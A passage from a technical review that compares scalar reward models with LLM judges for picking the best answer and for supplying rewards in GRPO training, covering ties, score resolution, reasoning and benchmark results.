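| Reasoning judge, 32B | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| Reasoning judge, 32B, five votes per pair | 83.0% | 91.8% | 64.3% |

The smaller judge beat a scalar model almost four times its size by 26 points on MATH because it was much better at recognizing correct mathematics. Finer scores can't explain the gap, since the judge gives no scores and the scalar model hardly ever ties. Having the larger judge vote five times on each pair added only about two points overall, so most of its lead came from the individual verdicts.

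Different training data is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for the smaller judge, since about 70% of its training sample came from Skywork-Reward's own preference pairs. The starting model may matter more, because the judges started from DeepSeek-R1 models that were already good at mathematics, while the scalar model started from Gemma 2. The main best-of-32 comparison lacks the right control, which would be a judge trained to answer directly, using the same data and base model. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0 with reasoning and 79.5 without, which suggests that reasoning contributed a good deal.

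Zhou and colleagues found that judges did much less well in JETTS, which tests choosing among ten answers. The two best judges scored 0.177 and 0.171, and the best scalar reward model scored 0.113, on a scale where 0 matches the default answer and 1 is perfect selection. But those judges had 70 billion parameters, while the largest scalar model had 27 billion, and judges with about 8 billion did much worse. In mathematics, no judge reliably beat majority voting, and in code most judges picked answers that were worse than the default.

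Score resolution mattered, as comparing answers in pairs worked better than rating them from 1 to 5 on nearly every dataset. The judges were so lenient that they often gave many of the ten answers the same top rating, and the most lenient gave it to all ten. Performance could range from very poor to almost perfect depending on how the user broke the ties. The upper end of that range does not measure a judge's ability, since a judge that gives every answer a 5 would get a perfect result if every tie happened to be broken correctly. Pairwise comparison avoids most ties but takes 45 comparisons for ten answers. It did not remove the errors in mathematics and code, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the judges' poor reasoning.

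JETTS also tested verifiers as guides while a model was writing a solution, keeping the most promising partial solutions at each step. A scalar process reward model with only 7 billion parameters did best, at 0.195, while the best judge reached 0.138. The judges' training had not prepared them to evaluate partial solutions.

### When reasoning repairs a verdict and when it spoils one

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, compared direct and reasoned verdicts from the same models. In one task, similar to a shell game, a model watches a video in which an object goes under one of three cups and the cups change places. It then chooses between two written records of where the object was at each stage. The videos come in pairs with the same beginning and end but different swaps in between, so each record is correct for only one video. A model succeeds only if it picks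 the right record for both videos, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

All four models scored below 10% when their verdicts were read directly from the probabilities of the two answer letters, because they usually chose the same record for both videos. When they reasoned in writing first, Qwen3-VL scored 100%, GLM-4.5V 90% and InternVL3.5 70%, while Molmo2 scored only the 25% expected from guessing.

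The direct scores contained some information that the verdicts did not show. When the video changed, Qwen's probabilities shifted towards the correct record 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Finer scores could therefore have recovered a little of the loss, but most of the gain came from reasoning, which let the models work out the object's position after each swap. Direct verdicts still failed when Weng and Huang gave the models a list of the swaps, but were right every time when they gave the models those positions.

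On ordinary videos, where a model first has to find the relevant event, reasoning brought no significant gain under the same settings. When one of the two statements denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL. Of the 440 wrong Qwen verdicts examined, 396 concluded that the event never occurred. The model had missed something in the video, and its reasoning then led it to the wrong statement.

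Weng and Huang also had the models choose the best of five answers to questions about these videos, but only using direct scores. Choosing with Qwen raised accuracy from 44% for the first answer to about 53%, while choosing with InternVL raised it to about 48%. InternVL had looked like the better verifier on statements that denied an event, scoring 86.5% with the video, but it still scored 74.6% without the video.

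## Which kind of reward model picks the best open-ended answer?

Chat replies, stories and long explanations have no final answer to check, and majority voting doesn't work because no two responses are the same. The reward model therefore has to choose by itself. In most of the experiments below, the "best" answer is the one another language model preferred, so the results are less certain than those in mathematics.

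### A judge that ties two pairs in three

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers. Two came from the same version of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its picks with quality labels released with the data.

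GPT-5 picked the best answer in 31.6% of prompts and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave the same score to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the labels tied only 16.1% of pairs. GPT-5's tie rate amounts to 1.5 effective score levels within a prompt, fewer than the two of a yes/no judge that accepts half of the answers. At least two answers shared the top score in 99% of prompts, so choosing randomly among them would have found the best answer at most about half the time, even if it had always been among them.

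Landesberg also had five other judges rate the answers to 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Pairs tied | Other pairs ordered correctly | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 75% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 60% | 19% |

The last four judges tied about equally often, but they recovered between 19% and 48% of the gain. Those that ordered the pairs they separated more accurately mostly recovered more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on the pairs they separated, but GPT-5.2 separated far more pairs and recovered much more of the gain. Its finer scores only partly explain this. The additional pairs were probably harder, so GPT-5.2 must also have been the better judge to stay as accurate.

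When Landesberg rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels, recovery stayed at 20.7% on the prompts tested, but this was a weak test because the judge used only about 20 values to begin with. In a more informative simulation that held the judge's noise fixed, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5. Twenty levels therefore reduce recovery only slightly if a judge spreads its scores over them, which GPT-5 didn't do within a prompt.

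These ties can't be attributed to reasoning, because the main experiment didn't vary it. Landesberg prompted GPT-5 to write a single integer with no explanation. In a side test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, a difference of about 12 prompts, but Landesberg gives no margin of error.

### Does comparing answers directly help?

Landesberg used 7,000 pairs of answers to test whether GPT-5 couldn't tell similar answers apart or could but gave them the same score. This time, GPT-5 saw both answers and wrote which was better or that they were tied. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures.

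The most useful evidence comes from 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had tied when it rated the answers separately, although the labels favoured one of them. In the direct comparison, it chose a side in 98% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The separate ratings had hidden a good deal of what the judge could detect. (In the *J1* experiments, by contrast, training a judge to avoid ties mostly produced distinctions that were little better than chance.)

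The benefit is much less certain with four answers. Landesberg first ranked the answers to each prompt using whatever comparisons were available, which raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But 41% of pairs were still tied, and almost no prompts had all six pairwise comparisons, so a stricter test included all six.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate ratings | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
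| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Direct comparison did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and the 40 prompts can't be typical, since GPT-5's separate ratings recovered almost four times as much of the gain on them as in the main experiment. But Gondara and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that a tournament picked worse answers than 0–100 ratings did. The gain in best-of-2 is well supported, though it may not carry over to picking the best of four answers.

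### Long answers and the cost of a tie

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers that run from 200 to more than 30,000 tokens. Four parts are open-ended: general questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat and writing. In each, the reward model has to pick one chosen answer over three rejected ones. A fifth part, on mathematics, uses pairs of answers.

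GPT-4o rated the open-ended answers against criteria it had written for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat each of the others. The open-ended results therefore measure agreement with labels produced by these two models, not with human judgments. When later asked to pick the best of four answers, even GPT-4o agreed with the labels on only 47–60% of prompts, depending on the part.

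The table shows the two best scalar models on the open-ended parts, the overall leader and the three best judges. The open-ended column averages the four parts, weighted by number of prompts.

| Reward model | Type | Open-ended, best-of-4 | Mathematics, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B reward model | scalar | 75.9% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | scalar | 75.3% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
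| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | scalar | 74.2% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 73.2% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 72.1% | 80.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 66.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |

The best scalar models beat the best judge by 2 to 3 points on open-ended answers, but a judge leads by more than 11 points on mathematics. The small Skywork model leads overall because of the general questions, on which it scored 87.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 85.9% on them, and no other leading model scored above 61.1%.

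The judges in this table saw all the answers together and picked one. When they rated each answer separately, they did far worse, because they often gave several answers the same rating. Huang and colleagues count a prompt as an error if any rejected answer ties with the chosen one. Under this rule, a judge that gives all four answers an 8 scores 0%, while a scalar model that outputs random numbers scores 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 9.3% on the general questions.

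In practice, a user would break a tie at random and often get the chosen answer anyway. The true accuracy is unknown without the individual ratings, but at most half of the errors would become correct picks, which would happen if every error were a two-way tie for first place.

| Judge | Picks from all answers | Rates each answer, ties count as errors | Upper limit with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
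| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% | 70.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% | 70.6% |

For three of the five judges, even the upper limit is lower than their score when picking. The scoring rule exaggerates the harm done by separate ratings, but at least for these three some of it is real. (The table leaves out Claude Opus 4 because its published overall rating score is lower than its score on every part.)

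Judges trained specifically for evaluation often failed to give a valid reply. Selene-1 Mini, with 8 billion parameters, gave an invalid reply to 71% of the open-ended prompts when rating answers and 8% when picking the best one. For Skywork-Critic 8B, the figures were 74% and 69%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since most of these judges had been trained to choose between exactly two answers. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they could recognize a good long answer.

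Answer length affected a generative and a scalar reward model differently in a test by Huang and colleagues. They inserted factual errors or harmful phrases into one answer of each pair and a harmless counterpart at the same place in the other, using answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o, the generative model, missed more of the problems as the answers grew longer, especially those in the middle. The accuracy of the scalar model, from Skywork, depended little on length, but it caught problems best near the end. When the team trained models of both types on preference pairs of different lengths, the length of the training answers affected the generative models but had little effect on the scalar ones.

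### Picking the answer that suits the user

The best answer can also depend on who it is for. *RMGAP* starts with a request, such as one to define armed robbery, and has language models write four answers in different styles. It then writes a new prompt to suit each answer, such as a request for a precise definition for legal documents or for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model has to find the answer that fits each prompt.

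| Reward model | Pairs | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ranks all four together | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters matched a judge almost 30 times its size and ranked answers more consistently. Across a prompt and two rewordings with the same meaning, the scalar model kept the answers in the same order in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the judge. Some of the judge's inconsistency may come from answer position, because the test shuffled the answers before the judge ranked them. The test also requires all four answers to stay in the same order, although best-of-n only needs the same winner.

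The three Qwen2.5 rows use the same model without further training, so training can't explain the differences between them. Reading the probability of "yes" instead of a written rating more than doubled the model's best-of-4 accuracy. Some of this gain again comes from the scoring rule, which counts ties as errors and puts the written ratings below the 25% expected from guessing. But the probability of "yes" also beat the model's ranking of the four answers, which had no ties, by 7 points.

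With this readout, the untrained 7B model also picked the best answer more often than five of the eight scalar models tested, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 49%. So a scalar head doesn't guarantee good choices, and much of the Skywork model's lead probably comes from its training. The comparison didn't test reasoning, because the judges were prompted to write only the verdict.

### Where reasoning judges lead on pairs

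Two families of reasoning judges allow a closer look at what reasoning adds. One is *RM-R1*, described earlier, from Chen and colleagues. The other is the branch-and-rethink model from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which first chooses one to three criteria that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in both answers. It then rereads the answers with those problems in mind and picks the better one. Like *RM-R1*, it was trained with a reward based on its final verdict.

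Scalar models are still ahead on RewardBench. INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1, while the 14-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink judge scored 92.1 and the best *RM-R1* judge scored 91.4. The gap is wider on the hard chat questions, where INF-ORM scored 91.0 and the two judges scored 82.4 and 83.1.

The order reverses on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors and ignores style. INF-ORM scored 70.9, the best *RM-R1* judge 83.9 and the branch-and-rethink judge 85.9. In the results by subject, most of the judges' lead comes from mathematics and code.

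| RM-Bench subject | Best scalar model in that subject | *RM-R1*, 32B | Branch-and-rethink, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.3 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | 71.4 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Code | 59.4 | 74.1 | 79.8 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 95.4 | 93.7 |

The judges beat the best scalar model by 15 to 21 points in mathematics and code but by only 3 to 6 in chat, and they are slightly behind it in safety. They were also built from different starting models than the scalar models, so even their lead in chat may not be due to reasoning alone.

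Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same pairs, either to reason before its verdict or to write the verdict directly. Both versions choose between two answers in writing, so the score format can't explain the difference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 pairs, verdict only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
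| About 9,000 pairs, with reasoning | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| All pairs, verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| All pairs, with reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Reasoning helped most on RMB, a benchmark that tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios. It added 5 to 7 points there and barely helped on RewardBench. The reasoning versions also had a training advantage, because they learned from stronger models' explanations, and explanations contain more information than a label. With all the pairs, the training method also differed, and only the reasoning version used reinforcement learning.

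The kind of reasoning also matters. The *RM-R1* prompt has the judge first classify each question as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes and weighs criteria suited to the question. For mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors. Chen and colleagues added these elements one at a time to a judge trained by reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Hard chat questions | Reasoning questions |
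|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| With criteria | 82.5 | 94.2 |
| With criteria and sorting of questions | 82.6 | 96.3 |

Prompting the model to write criteria added 1 point on hard chat questions, and prompting it to sort the questions added 2 points on reasoning questions. This fits the idea that judging preference requires weighing several qualities, while judging correctness requires working through the problem. But 1 point on hard chat is only about five questions, and reinforcement learning contributed far more than either prompt change. Reinforcement learning did lower accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 95.8 to 92.5, though training first on explanations from stronger models recovered nearly all of this loss.

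Jiao and colleagues found that training data mattered about as much as the design of the reasoning. Removing the second reading from their 14-billion-parameter judge lowered its average score on the three benchmarks by 2.5 points, while removing the most important of its four training datasets lowered it by 2.2. They also trained a version to rate how strongly it preferred an answer, from −3 to 3, instead of just naming the better one. This change lowered average accuracy from 84.2 to 82.5. Only one of the datasets had graded labels, so they used a fixed value of 2 for every preference in the others, which taught the judge little about finer differences.

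### From winning pairs to picking one answer

RMB also has a best-of-n test, which lets readers compare the same reward models on judging pairs and on picking the best of several answers. The last two columns cover only the helpfulness scenarios, which are closest to everyday open-ended requests.

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB, pairs | RMB, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
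| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted judge | 84.2 | 61.0 | 83.8 | 70.5 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | scalar | 82.8 | 65.9 | 81.8 | 67.9 |
| Branch-and-rethink 14B | reasoning judge | 92.1 | 85.9 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| *RM-R1* 32B, from Qwen2.5 | reasoning judge | 91.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 63.6 |
| Branch-and-rethink 8B | reasoning judge | 91.0 | 85.0 | 76.9 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 47.2 |

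RewardBench and RM-Bench scores are poor guides to selection here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest RM-Bench score in the table but is the best at picking answers, while the Skywork model is second on RewardBench and the worst at picking them. Accuracy on RMB's own pairs predicts selection much better, and it ranks these seven models in the same order as their best-of-n scores. The longer list compiled by Jiao and colleagues has some exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which scored 81.5 on pairs but only 63.9 on best-of-n.

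Neither family has a clear advantage in the last column. A 7-billion-parameter scalar model was slightly better at picking the best answer than the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge still has the highest overall RMB score of the seven models because it does better on harmlessness, but it takes 15.9 seconds per comparison, against 0.25 seconds for INF-ORM.

Even on the same prompts, accuracy on pairs overstates how often a reward model finds the best answer, because the best answer has to win every comparison. The scalar Skywork model in *RMGAP* got 70% of pairs right but scored the right answer above all three others 49% of the time. If its errors were independent, that figure would be 34% (0.70³). It is higher because errors tend to fall on the same prompts.

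A pairwise win is also worth less when the candidate answers are more alike. In Landesberg's tests with separate ratings, the judge's picks recovered 87% of the possible gain on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, but 21% on the four similar answers from Chatbot Arena. A small pilot came closest to ordinary best-of-n, with four answers sampled from one model for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.70 with those of a stronger judge, but its picks recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

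## What happens when the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. How much a gap counts depends on the algorithm. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and the reward model scores them. GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

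advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage.

If a judge gives all eight answers to a prompt an 8, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Tied scores also contribute nothing when the judge's score is mixed with another reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the advantages then depend only on the other reward.

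Suppose seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7. The mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the seven get advantages of about +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65. A one-point difference in rating now strongly penalizes a single answer. If the eighth answer had scored 1 instead of 7, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the gap.

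That 7 may also be due to sampling chance. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each an 8 in 90% of traces and a 7 in the rest. All eight will tie in 43% of groups, and in the other 57% the policy will get a full-strength update based only on chance.

A scalar head almost never gives every answer in a group the same score, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify noise in the scores. If eight equally good answers score 2.00, 2.01 and so on up to 2.07, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, just as they would if the scores ran from 2 to 9 in whole steps.

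### When the division helps and when it hurts

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards does little harm when the answers differ in quality by much more than the noise, but when their quality is nearly equal, the advantages are mostly noise. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division made the policy's answers better and more varied. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the random error in GRPO's update for a prompt. For a given amount of noise, this bound doubles when the variance of the rewards halves. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models often give similar pictures almost the same score, and calls the result an "illusory advantage".

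Averaging many verdicts makes a score finer, but it also allows smaller gaps between rewards, which dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies. With eight rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of any group that isn't tied lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division affects all such groups about equally. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, used an average as its reward, the share of respondents (40 people, for example) who had named a recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person named and the other lists contain no match, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the team controlled the length of its lists, so the team regards the magnification as a worst case. The same arithmetic applies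 to a judge's yes/no verdicts averaged over 40 traces.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes two variants of GRPO that change this step. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the answer that scored 7 would get −0.875, and an answer that scored 1 in its place would get −6.125. DAPO skips groups where all rewards are equal. If the judge's scores don't reflect a difference between answers, neither variant can recover it.

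### Do finer written scores train better policies?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, a judge wrote a critique and then gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and the weighted total became the reward. They trained two small policies with GRPO in groups of eight, using two different judges, and had a stronger model grade the results on four test sets.

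Ratings produced fewer tied pairs than true/false verdicts in all eight settings and fewer completely tied groups in seven. Completely tied groups matter more for GRPO. If six of a group's eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, more than half of the pairs are tied, but the policy still learns from the group.

Ratings led to a better policy than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight, although most gains were small. The largest raised the test score from 0.557 to 0.589. This judge's ratings matched the majority view of three stronger models less often than its true/false verdicts did, so the finer rewards apparently made up for somewhat less accurate judgements. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, so a finer scale doesn't reliably help when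 the judge can't use it well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also varied the critique. Policies trained on verdicts that followed a critique did better than those trained on verdicts alone in seven comparisons, worse in eight and equally well in one. No arrangement consistently reduced ties. So a short critique before the verdict did not make rewards noticeably coarser here, perhaps because each reward combined several verdicts.

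Giving a verdict and then a critique worked best in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge if it comes first. That could explain why this order beat critique-first judging, but not why it beat giving a verdict alone, because text written after a verdict can't change it. The advantage over verdicts alone must come from the different wording of the prompt or from chance.

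### Why low reward variance slows learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. The speed depends on the reward variance, meaning how much the reward varies among the answers the policy is likely to write.

Each training step adds up contributions from the policy's answers. An answer contributes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely, multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. If all likely answers have nearly the same reward, every multiplier is close to zero, and the policy barely moves. The proof also rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

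(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

For example, rewards of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 rank three answers in the same order as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. But the variance of the first set is 160,000 times smaller, which makes the minimum training time about 54 times as long. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The variance also depends on the policy. A policy that rarely produces good answers learns little from a reward model, even one that clearly separates good answers from bad ones. This is one reason accuracy on RewardBench 2 poorly predicted the results of reinforcement learning.

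To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B and used a high-quality reward model as the gold scorer. They made a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. Its average variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models, which ordered only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The gold score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on an ordinary reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself, though the gains levelled off sooner.

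Over one epoch, improvement in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, but these figures come from only six reward models. With smaller policies, the correlation with variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41, and a measure that combined variance with accuracy usually predicted improvement better than variance alone.

The result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so dividing all the rewards for a prompt by 1,000 leaves its advantages almost unchanged, and this particular low-variance model would probably have done about as well as the gold scorer. When Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with four public reward models, the one with the lowest variance gave the largest improvement for one policy,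 and all four did about equally well for another.

Still, when rewards are nearly equal, GRPO only exchanges a weak signal for a strong one that may be mostly noise.

### From probabilities to rankings

The *RRC* experiments (August 2026) come closest to a direct comparison of scalar and generative reward models as training signals. The team trained both kinds on HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 human preferences, starting from the same Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The scalar models learned only which answer people preferred, while the generative models also learned from the dataset's written feedback. The generative 3B model was clearly better than its scalar counterpart at ranking pairs on two benchmarks, but it had only a small lead when both served as rewards.

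To get a reward from the generative reward model, the team used the policy's default answer to the prompt as a reference. The reward model compared each sampled answer with this reference, reasoned about the two, and chose the better one. The sampled answer's reward was the probability of the token that represented it.

After the judge reasons, this probability may carry little information beyond which answer won. When the team tested a related judge that reasons and then scores one answer at a time, its probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in only 11.7%. The team calls this collapse and considers it a main reason why good judges make disappointing rewards. They didn't publish the same figures for the pairwise judge used to train the policies, or for a judge that doesn't reason.

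Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction, ignores the probabilities and counts wins. It has two versions:

- In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the eight sampled answers with one another, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. If the verdicts form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a program drops the verdicts with the least support until a consistent order remains.
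- In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each sampled answer with eight fixed answers, called anchors, which an earlier version of the policy wrote before training. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

Either version can repeat each comparison eight times and take a majority vote.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 requests on which a judge, here GPT-5, compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. The rates are adjusted so that longer answers don't have an advantage. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned before answering and scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

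| Reward | Scores or comparisons per prompt | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8 | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Probability after reasoning | 8 | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Probability without reasoning | 8 | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Self-competitive ranking | 28 | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Self-competitive ranking, 8 votes | 224 | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 64 | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Anchor-guided ranking, 8 votes | 512 | 37.5% | 41.3% |

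Ranking beat the probability reward with both sizes of reward model, when the policy answered without reasoning, and on two other chat benchmarks. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences between the two ranking methods could be due to chance. Their combined lead over the probability reward is much less likely to be.

Using anchors takes fewer comparisons only with three or fewer anchors for eight answers, although the team presents it as the more efficient method. With eight anchors, it takes more than twice as many comparisons as the alternative. Training with anchors and voting still took only 11.8 hours, compared with 10.5 for the probability reward and 8.2 for the scalar model, partly because the team ran eight copies of the judge in parallel while the policy trained.

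### Does collapse explain the gain?

Collapse does not seem to be the main problem, because removing the judge's reasoning did not recover most of the gain from ranking. Removing the reasoning raised the win rate by 1.0 point with the 3B reward model and lowered it by 0.7 points with the 8B one. When the policy was a Qwen2.5 model instead, removing the reasoning lowered the win rate from 30.9% to 28.4%.

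This test has a weakness, because removing the reasoning can also make the judge less accurate. That loss of accuracy might cancel out any benefit from a finer reward. The probabilities may also have stayed extreme, as Girrbach and colleagues found for judges that said "yes" or "no" without reasoning.

The team's comparison with equal numbers of judge calls is more informative. They computed the probability reward with the 3B judge, using as many calls as ranking uses. One version averaged the probabilities over several traces, which should restore the intermediate values that a single trace loses.

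| Reward, with the same number of judge calls | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|
| Average probability over traces | 30.1% |
| Majority vote over traces | 32.8% |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 35.8% |
| Self-competitive ranking | 36.4% |

Averaging did no better than a single trace, which had reached 31.4%, so a lack of intermediate values can't be the whole problem. Extra computation can't fully explain ranking's gain of about 5 points over a single trace, since a majority vote with the same number of calls gained only 1.4.

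The theory of reward variance supports the same conclusion. Rewards split between 0 and 1 have the highest possible variance on that scale, and policies often learn mathematics from such rewards. Collapse does the most damage when the answers to a prompt all score near 0 or all score near 1. Suppose a policy's eight answers all beat the reference, with probabilities between 0.990 and 0.999. GRPO will scale up those tiny differences as if they were large, whether or not they mean anything.

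The gain more likely comes from the variety of opponents. The probability reward compares every answer with a single reference, so a good answer and an excellent one may both win almost every time, however many traces the judge writes. Against eight anchors of different quality, the good answer might win five times and the excellent one eight. The team similarly credits ranking with preserving the relative quality of the answers. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors would show whether counting wins adds anything beyond this variety, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

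Ranking has its own distortions. If three answers each win five times against the anchors, they tie. In self-competitive ranking, an answer's reward depends on which other answers happen to be in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies this dependence and reports that, with a bonus for variety, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changed the mix of answers that training settled on by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

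### Rankings also help scalar reward models

A scalar head has no verdict token whose probability could collapse, but *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that scalar scores also work better as ranks. The paper compared ordinary GRPO with a method that ranks eight answers and gives them evenly spaced advantages, from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. Both used the same scalar reward model, Skywork. The paper argues that Bradley-Terry training teaches a reward model which answer is better, but that the size of the gap is less reliable.

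With policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the ranked version reached higher rewards than GRPO and won more often when a language model compared their answers at the same stage of training. It also matched GRPO's final reward in fewer steps, and at that point it won 52% of comparisons with the fully trained GRPO policy.

Some of this speed may come from larger steps. A formula from Choi and colleagues implies that, with eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71 for ranks and 1 for GRPO, and the ranked policy moved away from its starting point faster. Ranks also exaggerate tiny gaps, since two almost equal scores still end up 0.57 apart. But if ranks help even a scalar model, part of the gain in the *RRC* experiments may come from the ranks rather than the generative judges. A fair comparison would treat the scalar model's scores the same way, but the *RRC* team did not run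 one.

### Training directly on pairwise verdicts

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also builds rewards from comparisons, but it keeps some information about how close each comparison was. Its judge is a Llama 3.1 8B model trained first on long traces by QwQ-32B and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict. One version names the better answer, and the other gives a graded verdict from −3 to 3 with no zero, so neither allows a tie.

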